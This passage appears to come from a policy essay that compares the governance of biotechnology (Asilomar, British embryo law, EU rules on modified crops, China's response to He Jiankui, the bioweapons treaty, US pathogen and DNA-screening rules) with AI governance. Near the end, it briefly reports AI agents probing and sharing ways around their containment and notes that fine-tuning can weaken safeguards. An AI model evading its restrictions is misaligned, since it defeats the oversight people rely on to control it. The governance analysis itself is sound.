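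Jasanoff and Hurlbut also use Asilomar to criticise the idea of "law lag", the belief that science moves ahead and law can only follow. They object that this belief gives scientists the authority to announce what is new and when the public should respond to it. The idea took hold early. Dworkin opened his article by asserting that conventional legal institutions "cannot cope adequately with the social issues raised by rapid scientific advance". Yet he had watched the threat of ordinary liability change the scientists' behaviour overnight, and a city council had legislated faster than NIH. The history of recombinant DNA is stronger evidence that Congress found it hard to act than that law as a whole had to lag.

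*Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025), written for the fiftieth anniversary, argued that the meeting's main legacy was its approach to self-regulation. Hurlbut thinks this approach may secure scientists' autonomy for a while but has ultimately "engendered reactive distrust". Somerville offers some support for his view. In 1981 one of its aldermen asked the Genetics Institute's scientists how they expected residents to feel about a technique that had frightened experts five years earlier. In Cambridge, by contrast, no residents came to oppose Biogen's expansion in 1982. By then the city had debated the subject for six years and had its own rules, though the promise of jobs and taxes probably helped too.

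### What the absence of disasters proves

Nobody has linked an epidemic or a wave of cancer to the experiments that worried the biologists in 1974. This could mean that the rules worked, or that the danger was always small. Fredrickson argued that the clean record should not count in judging Asilomar, because the participants could not have foreseen it.

The record also does little to distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone starts by giving three possibilities equal weight.

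| Possibility | Chance of seeing no disaster | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk was small | 100% | 33% | 50% |
| The risk was large and the rules worked | 90% | 33% | 45% |
| The risk was large and the rules failed | 10% | 33% | 5% |

The last column is each starting weight multiplied by the chance of seeing no disaster, scaled so that the column adds up to 100%. The clean record nearly eliminates the third possibility but barely changes the balance between the other two.

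The period after NIH relaxed the rules provides better evidence. If strict containment had been preventing frequent disasters, some should have followed once far more laboratories could work with less protection. None did, even though factories grew altered bacteria by the thousands of litres. In June 1982 a technician at Biogen poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink, which caused alarm in the city but no known illness. In 1979 NIH researchers reported a direct test in which bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus were far less able to infect mice than the virus itself. The risk from most ordinary experiments was probably small.

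The early rules were still reasonable, because the biologists had no such evidence in 1975 and an altered organism that spread could have been impossible to recall. They also chose rules that they could loosen as they learned more, which is close to the trial and error that Collingridge recommended. The good record does not extend to every experiment. Scientists have much less experience with the most dangerous kinds, such as those using DNA from the worst pathogens, because the guidelines first prohibited them and later strictly controlled them.

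## Biotechnology laws and treaties: what held and what failed

The scientists' rules for recombinant DNA covered only one branch of biotechnology, and governments have made binding rules for several others. Five cases show how such rules hold up over time: a British statute on embryos, the EU's law on modified organisms, China's response to the first gene-edited children, the treaty against biological weapons, and American rules on dangerous pathogens and synthetic DNA. The rules differ in how long they took to make, who enforced them, how governments updated them and what went wrong.

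### The British embryo law

Louise Brown, the first child conceived through IVF, was born in England in July 1978. The government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock in 1982, and the committee reported in 1984. Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in November 1990, more than 12 years after her birth.

Much of the delay was political. In 1985 the MP Enoch Powell introduced a bill to ban research on embryos. It won its first main vote in the House of Commons by 238 to 66, and failed only because opponents used up the time for debate. If ministers had rushed a law through that year, Parliament might well have banned the work. By April 1990 opinion had moved, and MPs voted 364 to 193 to allow it. From 1985 the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists ran a voluntary licensing body, so clinics and laboratories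 had some oversight in the meantime.

The Act created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). Anyone doing research on human embryos needs a licence from the HFEA, which can inspect laboratories and withdraw licences. But it cannot license anyone to keep an embryo for more than 14 days after fertilisation, or past the appearance of the primitive streak (a faint line that marks the start of the body's main axis) if that comes sooner. Breaking this limit is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison.

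Warnock admitted that the 14-day limit on embryo research was somewhat arbitrary. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her remark that "everyone can count up to 14" and reports that she wanted a number because regulators could check it.

No British laboratory is publicly known to have broken the limit, but for most of the Act's history nobody could keep an embryo alive long enough to break it. Teams in Cambridge and New York first came close in 2016, when they reached 12 or 13 days. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, says scientists now destroy embryos at 14 days because the law requires it, not because the technique fails. The limit has therefore restricted research for only about ten of its 36 years. One advantage of setting it early was that no scientist had to give up a working experiment in 1990 to comply.

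Other parts of the Act became outdated sooner. It defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete". In 1997 scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, cloned without fertilisation by putting the nucleus of an adult cell into an egg. An anti-abortion group argued in court that the Act therefore did not cover cloned human embryos, and in November 2001 the High Court agreed. Britain then appeared to have no law against cloning a person. Parliament banned reproductive cloning 19 days after the judgment, before the Court of Appeal reversed it. In 2003 the House of Lords confirmed that the Act did cover cloned embryos, because Parliament had meant to regulate embryos however they were created.

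Parliament has fully revised the UK's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 only once, in 2008, when it rewrote much of the Act, including the definition of an embryo. A PoliticsHome opinion article says the Act has been updated only once, but Parliament has also made changes through regulations, which need a vote but not a full bill. It used them in 2001 to allow research on stem cells and in 2015 to allow mitochondrial donation, a treatment that combines DNA from three people to prevent certain inherited diseases. In 2016 the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority licensed gene editing in research embryos without any change in the law, since the work fell within its existing powers.

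The 14-day limit is harder to change because it is in the statute. The HFEA wants Parliament to extend it. According to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*, scientists would apply case by case to keep embryos for up to 28 days. Supporters hope to learn more about miscarriage and congenital disorders, which may begin in the third and fourth weeks. The main objection is that a limit does little to restrict research if it is extended as soon as scientists reach it. The two sides disagree about what people owe to an embryo, which evidence about safety cannot settle.

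The HFEA made its first concrete public proposals for reform in 2020, according to its *Modernising fertility law*. Its July 2026 papers report that its chief executive, Peter Thompson, picked out two government bills of interest, on health service records and on regulation for growth (HFEA, 2026). Neither was a bill to reform the 1990 Act. In June, a member of the House of Lords suggested that Parliament let ministers extend the 14-day limit by regulation (Parallel Parliament, 2026). That would make later changes much faster, but it would give people who dislike the research less reassurance than a fixed limit does.

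British law has a newer gap, similar to the one over cloning. It does not regulate embryo models, which are structures grown from stem cells that mimic early embryos. Cambridge Reproduction and the Progress Educational Trust published a voluntary code for research on them in 2024. The Nuffield Council supports the code but doubts that it will be enough if the models become much more like real embryos. It also advises against simply treating them as embryos in law, because a similar interpretation effectively halted the research in Australia. It proposes adding a separate category for them to the Act, banning anyone from implanting them in a person or animal, and letting the regulator try out lighter rules for other work with them.

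### The EU's definition of a modified organism

The European Union adopted its first directive on releasing genetically modified organisms in 1990, about two years after the proposal, and replaced it with a stricter one in 2001. Both directives defined a modified organism as one whose genetic material had been altered in a way that does not occur naturally through mating or recombination. Anyone who wanted to grow or sell one needed a risk assessment and official approval. The legislators exempted mutagenesis, in which breeders expose plants to radiation or chemicals and keep the useful mutants, because breeders had done this for decades without known harm.

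Governments were the first to disregard the procedure. The EU approved no new modified crops from October 1998 to May 2004. Several member states said they would block approvals until there were stricter rules on labelling and tracing, although the directive gave them no power to suspend the whole system. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay.

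Approvals resumed, but member states have still rarely reached the required majority for or against a modified crop, which has left the European Commission to decide. In 2015 the EU let each country ban cultivation on its own territory, and 17 did so. Farmers in the EU grow only one modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize that the EU approved in 1998. The law has restrained companies very effectively, but political opposition explains this as much as the risk assessments do.

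Gene editing then made the definition outdated. Since 2012, CRISPR has given scientists a cheap and fairly precise way to change a chosen piece of DNA. It can produce a plant with one small mutation that might also have arisen by chance. Breeders hoped the exemption for mutagenesis would cover such plants. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it did not, because legislators had exempted only methods with a long record of safe use.

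The ruling was a reasonable reading of the directive, but the outcome was odd. A breeder who used radiation to cause hundreds of random mutations needed no approval, while one who made a single known change had to go through the full procedure. The ruling was also hard to enforce. A laboratory can find a small mutation in imported grain, but it often cannot tell whether editing, ordinary breeding or chance produced it, so inspectors would have to rely on the seller's documents.

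The Commission proposed new rules in July 2023, five years after the ruling. Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal in December 2025. Parliament adopted the regulation on 17 June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026). Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026) gives the vote as 431 to 201, with 29 abstentions. The regulation applies two years after it enters into force, so breeders have to wait until at least the summer of 2028, ten years after the ruling.

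The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* explains that the new rules depend on the characteristics of the final plant, not the process used to create it. Category 1 covers plants with a limited number and type of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. The law treats these like ordinary plants once an authority has verified that they qualify. Plants with more complex changes fall into category 2 and still need a risk assessment and approval. The American policy of 1986 already focused on the product, and more than 35 years later the EU has moved partway towards that approach.

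The new line is also partly political. Shaw (2026), in *European Parliament Approves NGT Regulation*, notes that plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides cannot enter category 1, even if they meet its technical criteria. Organic farming groups still oppose the regulation because food from category 1 plants needs no label, although the seed does, and because they fear that patents will give a few companies control over seeds. The criteria for category 1 may also become outdated, since they rest on a 2020s judgement about which changes breeding could produce.

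### He Jiankui and China's criminal law

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, saying he wanted to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment because nobody knew how the changes would affect the children or their descendants, and because there were safer ways to prevent infection.

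In 2003 China's health ministry prohibited fertility clinics from altering the genes of human eggs, sperm or embryos for reproduction. Research guidelines issued the same year prohibited scientists from implanting embryos they had used in research. But ministry rules of this kind carried mainly administrative penalties, such as loss of a clinic's licence, and no criminal statute mentioned gene-edited embryos.

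Prosecutors therefore used an older offence. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted He and two colleagues of practising medicine illegally, since none of them was qualified as a doctor. He received three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan, and his colleagues received lighter sentences. The court also found that they had forged ethics documents. Existing law reached a new kind of conduct, but only indirectly, and a qualified fertility doctor who did the same thing might have escaped the charge.

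China closed that gap fairly quickly, with a criminal provision that took effect in March 2021, 27 months after the announcement. Anyone who implants a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal faces up to three years in prison in serious cases and up to seven in especially serious ones.

The pacing problem explains little of this case, because the ministry had banned the practice 15 years before anyone carried it out. Weak penalties and poor checking mattered more. He Jiankui needed patients, an embryologist and a hospital, and at each point somebody could have asked whether the ethical approval was genuine. Several American scientists also knew of his plans before the births. At least some advised him against them, but none raised a public alarm, and they had no legal duty to report him.

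Self-governance also failed to stop He Jiankui. In 2015, the organisers of an international summit on gene editing had said it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos for pregnancy before scientists had dealt with the safety problems and society had reached broad agreement. He did so anyway and presented his results at the next summit. A criminal law in force in 2018 might not have stopped him either, because he was willing to forge documents, but it would have given the people he depended on a stronger reason to refuse.

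### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention bans a class of weapons. Britain proposed a draft in 1969, governments began signing the treaty in April 1972, and it entered into force in March 1975, a month after the Asilomar meeting. Less than six years from draft to binding law is quick for a disarmament treaty. Governments managed it partly because the United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969 and because they left out any system of inspection.

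The negotiators banned agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production" in types or quantities that peaceful purposes cannot justify, rather than listing forbidden organisms. A government therefore cannot escape the ban by inventing something the drafters did not know about. The definition covered genetically modified organisms before most governments had heard of them, and the members agreed at later conferences that it also covers newer techniques.

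The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention almost at once, although it was one of the three governments that had agreed to keep the treaty's official copies. In the early 1970s it began a large expansion of its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, which claimed to do civilian research and employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from the site but could not force an inspection, and some Western scientists found the Soviet account plausible. Defectors described the Soviet biological weapons programme from 1989 onwards, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the outbreak's military origin in 1992, 13 years after the accident. In 1994 the biologist Matthew Meselson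 and his colleagues published a map showing that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the site.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have two main ways to deal with suspected cheating. They can ask for consultations, or they can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The Soviet Union was one of the five. No state used the complaint procedure until 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running military biological programmes. The council rejected Russia's request for an investigation.

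Members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add inspections in negotiations from 1995 to 2001. The United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of companies and defensive laboratories. This argument has some merit, because a state can use much of the same equipment for vaccines and for weapons, so an inspector may find nothing conclusive. Members have exchanged yearly declarations since 1987 to build confidence, but only around half of them submit one, and nobody verifies the contents. In 2022 they set up another working group on compliance and verification.

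The treaty on chemical weapons, which entered into force in 1997, offers a partial comparison because it has its own inspectors. They confirmed that members had finished destroying all their declared stockpiles in 2023. But Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013, so inspection does not guarantee compliance. It mainly makes cheating harder to hide and gives other governments evidence to act on.

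The Biological Weapons Convention has had some effect even though it has no inspectors. Nearly all states have joined it, and none openly claims a right to biological weapons. It also requires members to ban these weapons in their own law, which lets police and courts act against individuals. It is unclear how much the treaty has restrained governments, because many may have seen little military use for such weapons anyway.

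### American rules on dangerous pathogens

In the United States, anyone who possesses certain listed pathogens must register with the government, regardless of who funds the work. But rules on what scientists may do with pathogens have mostly been conditions of federal funding, as the NIH Guidelines were. The dispute centres on gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter an infectious agent in ways that can make it more harmful or help it spread. They do this to anticipate how a disease may evolve and to prepare vaccines. Critics fear that an accident could cause an outbreak of the kind the research is meant to prevent.

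| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2012 | Influenza researchers begin a voluntary pause that lasts about a year |
| March 2012 | First federal policy on research that others could misuse |
| October 2014 | The government pauses funding for some work on influenza and coronaviruses |
| December 2017 | It ends the pause and starts case-by-case review |
| May 2024 | A new policy combines the earlier ones, to apply from May 2025 |
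| May 2025 | President Trump suspends funding for dangerous work and orders a replacement |
| July 2026 | The replacement appears |

Trump signed his order the day before the 2024 policy was due to apply. The order gave officials 120 days to replace the policy, but they took more than 14 months. Scientists spent over a year under a suspension with no settled definition of what it covered. The executive branch could write the policy alone, so no legislature caused the delay.

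The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. An independent body must review any project that might fall into that category before a federal agency can fund it. Scientists must stop and report within 24 hours if their work turns out to meet the definition. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from more for up to five years.

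The policy also replaces a list-based approach with one based on risk. Older rules applied to named pathogens, so they could miss a new organism that was just as dangerous. The new one covers any biological agent if the research could have one of seven kinds of dangerous result and "significant negative societal consequences". That wording should last longer than a list, but scientists may disagree about whether it covers their work. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some supporters of tighter regulation feared that the vague wording would complicate the rules. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology objects to the ban itself and expects the policy to weaken the country's response to future outbreaks.

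Enforcement begins with the scientists, who must state in writing whether their proposals meet the definition. The review body may check up to 25% of the statements that say a project does not. If it checks that share at random, the chance that it checks none of k false statements is

(1 − 0.25)^k.

A scientist who makes one false statement has a 75% chance of avoiding a check, and one who makes five has about a 24% chance of avoiding a check on all five. Together with the threat of a five-year ban for the whole institution, these odds may deter deliberate lying. They do less to prevent honest mistakes, which a vague definition makes more likely.

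The policy largely does not cover laboratories without federal funding and only encourages them to adopt similar oversight. The U.S. government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research would require a statute.

AI has made this gap more worrying. In September 2025 researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that an AI model had written complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, and that some of the viruses worked. The viruses posed no danger to people, but they raised the question of whether later models could design ones that do. The July 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational work, except where it involves countries or institutions that the government considers a threat. It applies once scientists propose to make a dangerous design in the laboratory. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring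 AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor the risk.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A digital design for a pathogen cannot infect anyone until someone turns it into physical material. Most laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialist companies, which can check orders before filling them. In 2002 scientists showed why such checks matter by making poliovirus from synthetic DNA. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a series of reactive steps by companies and the federal government.

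Companies began using screening software in the mid-2000s, and the health department published voluntary guidance in 2010. The government first made screening a condition of research funding in April 2024, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. That was 22 years after the poliovirus experiment. Trump's May 2025 order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace this framework as well.

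They took 18 months. In the meantime, a stricter part of the old framework was due to apply from 13 October 2026. It would require suppliers to look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they do not resemble anything on a government list. Less than two weeks before that date, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued the promised guidance. On 5 November the White House replaced the whole framework.

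NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* considers the policy workable and stronger than the old one. Researchers with federal life sciences funding may buy DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check their customers and screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified, and the institute will also test whether the checks work. The rules also cover machines that make DNA in a laboratory. Full enforcement begins in October 2027.

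Privately funded customers are not covered, however, and a supplier that sells only to them has no obligation to screen. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack writes that screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes loses a sale, so a supplier that skips it may win the customer. Gammack runs a DNA company and would benefit if less careful competitors had to bear the same costs, but his account is consistent with the incentives suppliers face. He also warns that systems which compare orders with known threats may become less reliable as AI produces sequences unlike anything in nature. Compulsory screening would not solve that problem unless the screening also improved.

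A law requiring nucleic acid synthesis screening has unusually broad support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter whose signatories included DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced a bill in January 2026 that would direct the Commerce Department to require screening, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The House has a similar bill. In mid-November, NTI was still urging Congress to combine the two bills and pass them early in 2027.

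Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that if a law required foreign suppliers to screen in order to sell to American customers, many countries could end up with screening without a treaty. She also warns of gridlock in Congress and of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its own rules. Capture is a real danger here because the government depends on the suppliers for much of its technical knowledge.

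### Which rules worked

| Case | Time to make | Enforcement | Updating | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British embryo law | 12 years from the first IVF birth | Licences, inspections and prison sentences | Regulations, court rulings and a full revision in 2008 | Stem cell models fall outside it, and reform has stalled |
| EU law on modified organisms | About two years for the first directive | Strict for companies, weak against governments that blocked approvals | New regulation for edited plants, applying from 2028 at the earliest | It defined organisms by the method used |
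| Chinese rules on edited embryos | Ban in 2003, criminal provision 27 months after He's announcement | Conviction after the births | New criminal provision in 2021 | Weak penalties and checks before 2018 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Under six years from the British draft | No inspectors, and a veto in the Security Council | Agreed interpretations at conferences | A large Soviet programme stayed hidden for years |
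| American rules on pathogens and DNA | 22 years from the poliovirus experiment to the first funding condition on screening | Loss of federal money | Frequent replacement by the executive | Private work is largely outside them |

The British law has the best record, although Parliament passed it more than 12 years after the first IVF birth, so speed seems to have mattered less than the kind of regulator the law created. The HFEA can refuse permission before an experiment begins, inspect it while it is under way, and rely on criminal penalties if someone ignores the rules. It covers private clinics as well as public laboratories. The other four arrangements each lacked at least one of these features. China had a ban but little means of enforcing it, the weapons treaty had no inspectors, and American agencies had the most power over people who wanted their funding. The EU had a full approval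 system, but its member governments would not let it work as written.

Definitions based on purpose or effect lasted longer than those based on method. The weapons treaty's definition still works after half a century, while the EU's did not account for gene editing and the British one briefly seemed not to cover cloning. But a broad definition needs somebody with the authority to apply it. British judges could decide what counted as an embryo, while nobody had comparable power to decide whether the Soviet Union was making weapons. A precise number can also last, as the 14-day limit has, provided lawmakers set it where few people will want to cross it for some time.

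Lawmakers updated biotechnology rules most successfully when they kept the main principles in a statute and let a regulator or minister handle narrower questions. British scientists could begin gene editing under an existing licensing system, while European plant breeders waited for a new law. But rules can also be too easy to change. The US executive branch replaced its pathogen and screening policies before scientists and suppliers had much experience with the old ones, and after each replacement they did not know for a time what to prepare for.

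Five cases are too few to prove that these features caused the results, and the people bound by the rules had very different incentives. A British embryologist who broke the 14-day limit would have risked prison and their career for an experiment that no respectable journal would publish. Soviet leaders thought they were gaining a military advantage over an enemy that might also be cheating, and no licensing authority could have imposed a serious penalty on them.

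## How far the biotechnology comparison carries

People cite biotechnology in debates about AI to support opposite conclusions. Some argue that experts can govern themselves without binding law. They can quote Paul Berg, who said the most important lesson of Asilomar was that "scientists were capable of self-governance", according to California Curated's *The 1975 Asilomar Conference, Where Scientists Decided to Police Genetic Engineering*. Others argue that law can control a fast-moving science that even its practitioners do not fully understand. In *From Biotech to AI*, Pucci draws on her work with monoclonal antibodies, proteins that bind to one chosen target. Ethics committees monitored that research and regulators examined the products before companies could sell them, whereas AI products are already on the market.

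Those who stress self-governance usually leave out the role of NIH funding. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withhold its support. They also tend to leave out the Cambridge ordinance, the fear of lawsuits at Asilomar, and the statutes under which agencies approved the eventual products.

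Congress never passed a statute on recombinant DNA research, and the treaty on biological weapons did not stop the Soviet programme, two facts that those who stress law overlook. Pucci's example, antibodies, is also easy to regulate. Each antibody has a stated medical use, so doctors can test whether it works and what harm it does.

### RAND's four comparisons

Vermeer's RAND report, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), compares generative AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these four because influential people had already proposed copying the way they were governed, and because they differ considerably from one another. For each technology, he summarises the history, judges how well the rules worked, and lists how it resembles and differs from AI. He also rates the four on several characteristics.

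| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Military as well as civilian uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to entry | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
| Physical assets that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Vermeer gives AI no column because he thinks the answers depend on the kind of AI. If a system is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor, he suggests borrowing from nuclear controls, perhaps including an international agency. If it poses little risk, private bodies like those that set internet standards may be enough. Genetic engineering is the better model for systems that are dangerous but cheap to build. Governments would then have to rely more on developers' shared norms and on trusted bodies that can turn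 those norms into guidelines.

Vermeer attributes the success of the 1974 moratorium to a small community that agreed the risks were worth taking seriously, and to an agenda limited to technical safety questions. When scientists later called for a moratorium on editing human embryos, more people had a stake in the outcome, commercial interests were larger, and the disagreements were partly ethical. Leading scientists also disagreed about whether a moratorium would help.

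Vermeer infers that a halt to AI research would probably fail unless people first agreed on the risks. In March 2023 an open letter asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and many of its signatories ignored it. Vermeer allows that an incident that made the public starkly aware of catastrophic risk might change this. The attack on Hugging Face was a partial test. Some companies paused part of their work afterwards, but no general halt had followed by December 2026.

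Vermeer quotes a remark that "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half". He warns readers not to rely too heavily on any of his four cases, because those rules developed in a very different world.

The entry for military uses of genetic engineering shows how much the comparison depends on what the analyst includes. Vermeer answers "no" because he describes policy at the time of Asilomar and treats biological weapons as a separate subject. He also cites Fredrickson's view that the five Soviet scientists at the meeting, by joining the consensus, showed that science could remain united in a divided world. But South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) reports that Soviet molecular biologists had agreed to develop biological weapons in return for more laboratory funding, and that those at Asilomar "played dumb"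 about the state of Soviet science. An international agreement among AI researchers could have the same weakness if some of them also worked on secret military projects.

### Who pays and who has to agree

Berg pointed out in 2008 that most recombinant DNA researchers in the 1970s worked in public institutions, so they could meet and speak openly. Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* applied his point to AI, where most scientists work for private companies that keep their methods secret. Berg was warning about new technologies in general, and wrote that once corporate scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late" for researchers and the public to agree on rules. Blue and Hogan (2024) quote this passage in *Getting democracy wrong* when they criticize AI self-governance.

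The contrast is a little too simple, since Cobb (2025) notes in *Money and murder* that representatives of various companies attended the 1975 meeting. Vermeer lists private leadership as a feature that genetic engineering and AI share, though this describes gene editing today better than genetic engineering in the 1970s. Still, the difference in funding had large practical consequences. NIH could attach conditions to a biologist's grant without a new law from Congress. No public agency funds most of the work at OpenAI or Anthropic, so none has the same leverage over them.

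Private companies sometimes follow voluntary rules. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from AI, found that biotechnology companies followed the NIH Guidelines more rigorously than most universities did. Grace thinks they had strong incentives to comply and more money to spend on safety. The finding rests partly on the recollections of David Baltimore, who helped organise Asilomar. Compliance was probably also less of a disadvantage to these companies than a delay is to an AI developer. A firm developing a medicine already faced years of trials, so making its laboratory safer hardly affected its position against rivals.

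The number of people who have to agree matters too. The astronomer Martin Rees told Grace he suspected that a voluntary consensus was easier to reach in the 1970s because the field was small. Many of the scientists who signed the 1974 letter would otherwise have done the experiments themselves. More than 30,000 people signed the 2023 letter on AI, but a pause needed only a few companies to agree, and they did not. By this measure frontier AI is a small field, but its companies compete much more directly than university biologists did.

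In 2004 Berg gave further reasons to doubt that another Asilomar would succeed. The biologists had reached agreement before a settled opposition formed, and they had argued about safety rather than deeply held values. He thought newer disputes, such as those over embryonic stem cells and modified crops, involved too much economic self-interest and ethical conflict. He thought compromise on the ethical disputes might be possible only through politics, "where majority rule prevails". He did not mention AI, but disputes about AI also involve money and values. His argument is therefore a good reason to leave some questions to legislatures, even though he is the scientist people most often cite in support of self-governance.

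### Tracking and copying

Genetic engineering nearly always involves physical things, such as cell cultures or patients, and Vermeer notes that strict laws already govern much of this work, particularly clinical trials. The end product of AI development is a set of digital files. A model with 100 billion weights of two bytes each occupies 200 gigabytes, which someone could copy in about 27 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The copy would work exactly like the original, and the original would still be there, so the owner might not notice.

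A scientist can email a DNA sequence too, but the recipient still needs the physical DNA, and suppliers can screen orders for it. A stolen model also needs chips to run on, but many businesses already own suitable ones.

Encryption is a closer precedent than biotechnology for controlling something people can copy. In the 1970s American academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared losing intelligence. It tried and failed to stop the National Science Foundation from funding such research, then tried to use arms export rules against it. In 1979 the NSA began to discuss the problem openly with academics, who accepted that some national security review was legitimate.

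That agreement broke down as banks, hospitals and online shops came to need strong encryption. The government kept restricting exports, and American software companies lost sales to foreign competitors. The National Research Council criticized the controls in a 1996 report. Court cases and new legislation then weakened them, and the government largely dismantled them within a few years. The controls probably slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but motivated users obtained it anyway. Companies had also built weaker "export-grade" options into their products, and in 2023 experts were still finding security flaws linked to this practice.

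Vermeer concludes that policymakers should be wary of rules that depend heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights. This warning applies most clearly to models whose developers publish the weights. It is weaker for models that companies keep private, because companies have a commercial reason to guard their weights, whereas the academics who invented public-key cryptography wanted to publish it. Even so, the most capable state hackers may be able to steal the weights.

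### Grading risk and learning from experience

NIH could grade an experiment in advance because the scientist could describe it, but a company training a general-purpose model cannot describe beforehand everything the model will be able to do. The closest equivalents to the NIH grades are the capability levels in company safety frameworks, which developers usually assign to a model after training it.

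Biologists also had more time to correct their grades. Berg recalled that useful products took longer to arrive than scientists had expected in 1975, and that their number began to grow steadily only in the mid-1980s. By then NIH had been revising its rules for years. Chatbots gained hundreds of millions of users within a few years, so AI regulators have to learn while the public is already using the product. Their one advantage is that software can record what an AI system does, while an escaped bacterium leaves no such record. METR could reconstruct much of the Hugging Face attack from transcripts within weeks.

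The biologists' grades were biased. Berg, James Watson and Maxine Singer, another of the organisers, noticed that scientists considered their own experiments safe while accepting that other people's might be dangerous. Robert Pollack, whose telephone call had persuaded Berg to reconsider, told Grace that he would probably have rationalised away his concerns if they had threatened his own work. This bias is not specific to DNA research, so AI developers are likely to share it, which is a good reason to have someone other than the developer grade a model.

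Grace also shows why partial containment helps much less against a catastrophe than against minor accidents. Suppose dangerous organisms escape from a laboratory once a month on average, and better procedures halve that rate. The procedures prevent half the harm if each escape gives people a stomach ache, but they delay the disaster by about a month if a single escape would destroy civilisation.

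If escapes happen at random at an average rate of r per month, the chance of avoiding one for t months is

e^(−r × t).

At one escape a month, the chance of a year without an escape is about 0.0006%. At half that rate, it is 0.25%. For a 99% chance, the laboratory would have to reduce escapes to about one every 100 years. The NIH approach of matching containment to estimated risk therefore works well for AI failures that people can repair, such as leaked data. For an irreversible failure, safeguards would have to be almost perfect, and developers cannot yet prove that theirs are.

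### Whether it can spread or act by itself

Altered bacteria and AI agents might both escape containment. Escaped bacteria can multiply wherever they find food and suitable conditions, such as in a sewer or a human gut, whereas an AI model always needs computers. Unlike bacteria, however, AI agents can look for weaknesses in their containment. In 2026 OpenAI's agents looked for ways around their restrictions and shared what they found with other agents.

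Biologists could also weaken the organism itself, as Roy Curtiss did with his *E. coli* strain. Grace reports that the disabled bacteria were hardier than scientists had believed, but the approach still reduced the risk from an accident. AI developers have no reliable equivalent, because a little fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards they train into a model. AI containment therefore depends more on the barriers around a model, and the model may be able to test them.

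### The Asilomar AI principles

AI researchers have already tried to repeat Asilomar. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, held an invitation-only meeting at the same conference centre, which Quartz says the organisers chose deliberately. The meeting produced 23 voluntary principles on research, ethics and long-term issues, and thousands of people and organisations later signed them.

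Blue and Hogan find that the institute copied three main features of the original: the closed meeting of experts, the guiding principles and the call for a temporary halt. But it reversed the order. The biologists stopped first and wrote their rules during the pause. The institute published its letter calling for a pause in March 2023, six years after its conference and a week after OpenAI released GPT-4.

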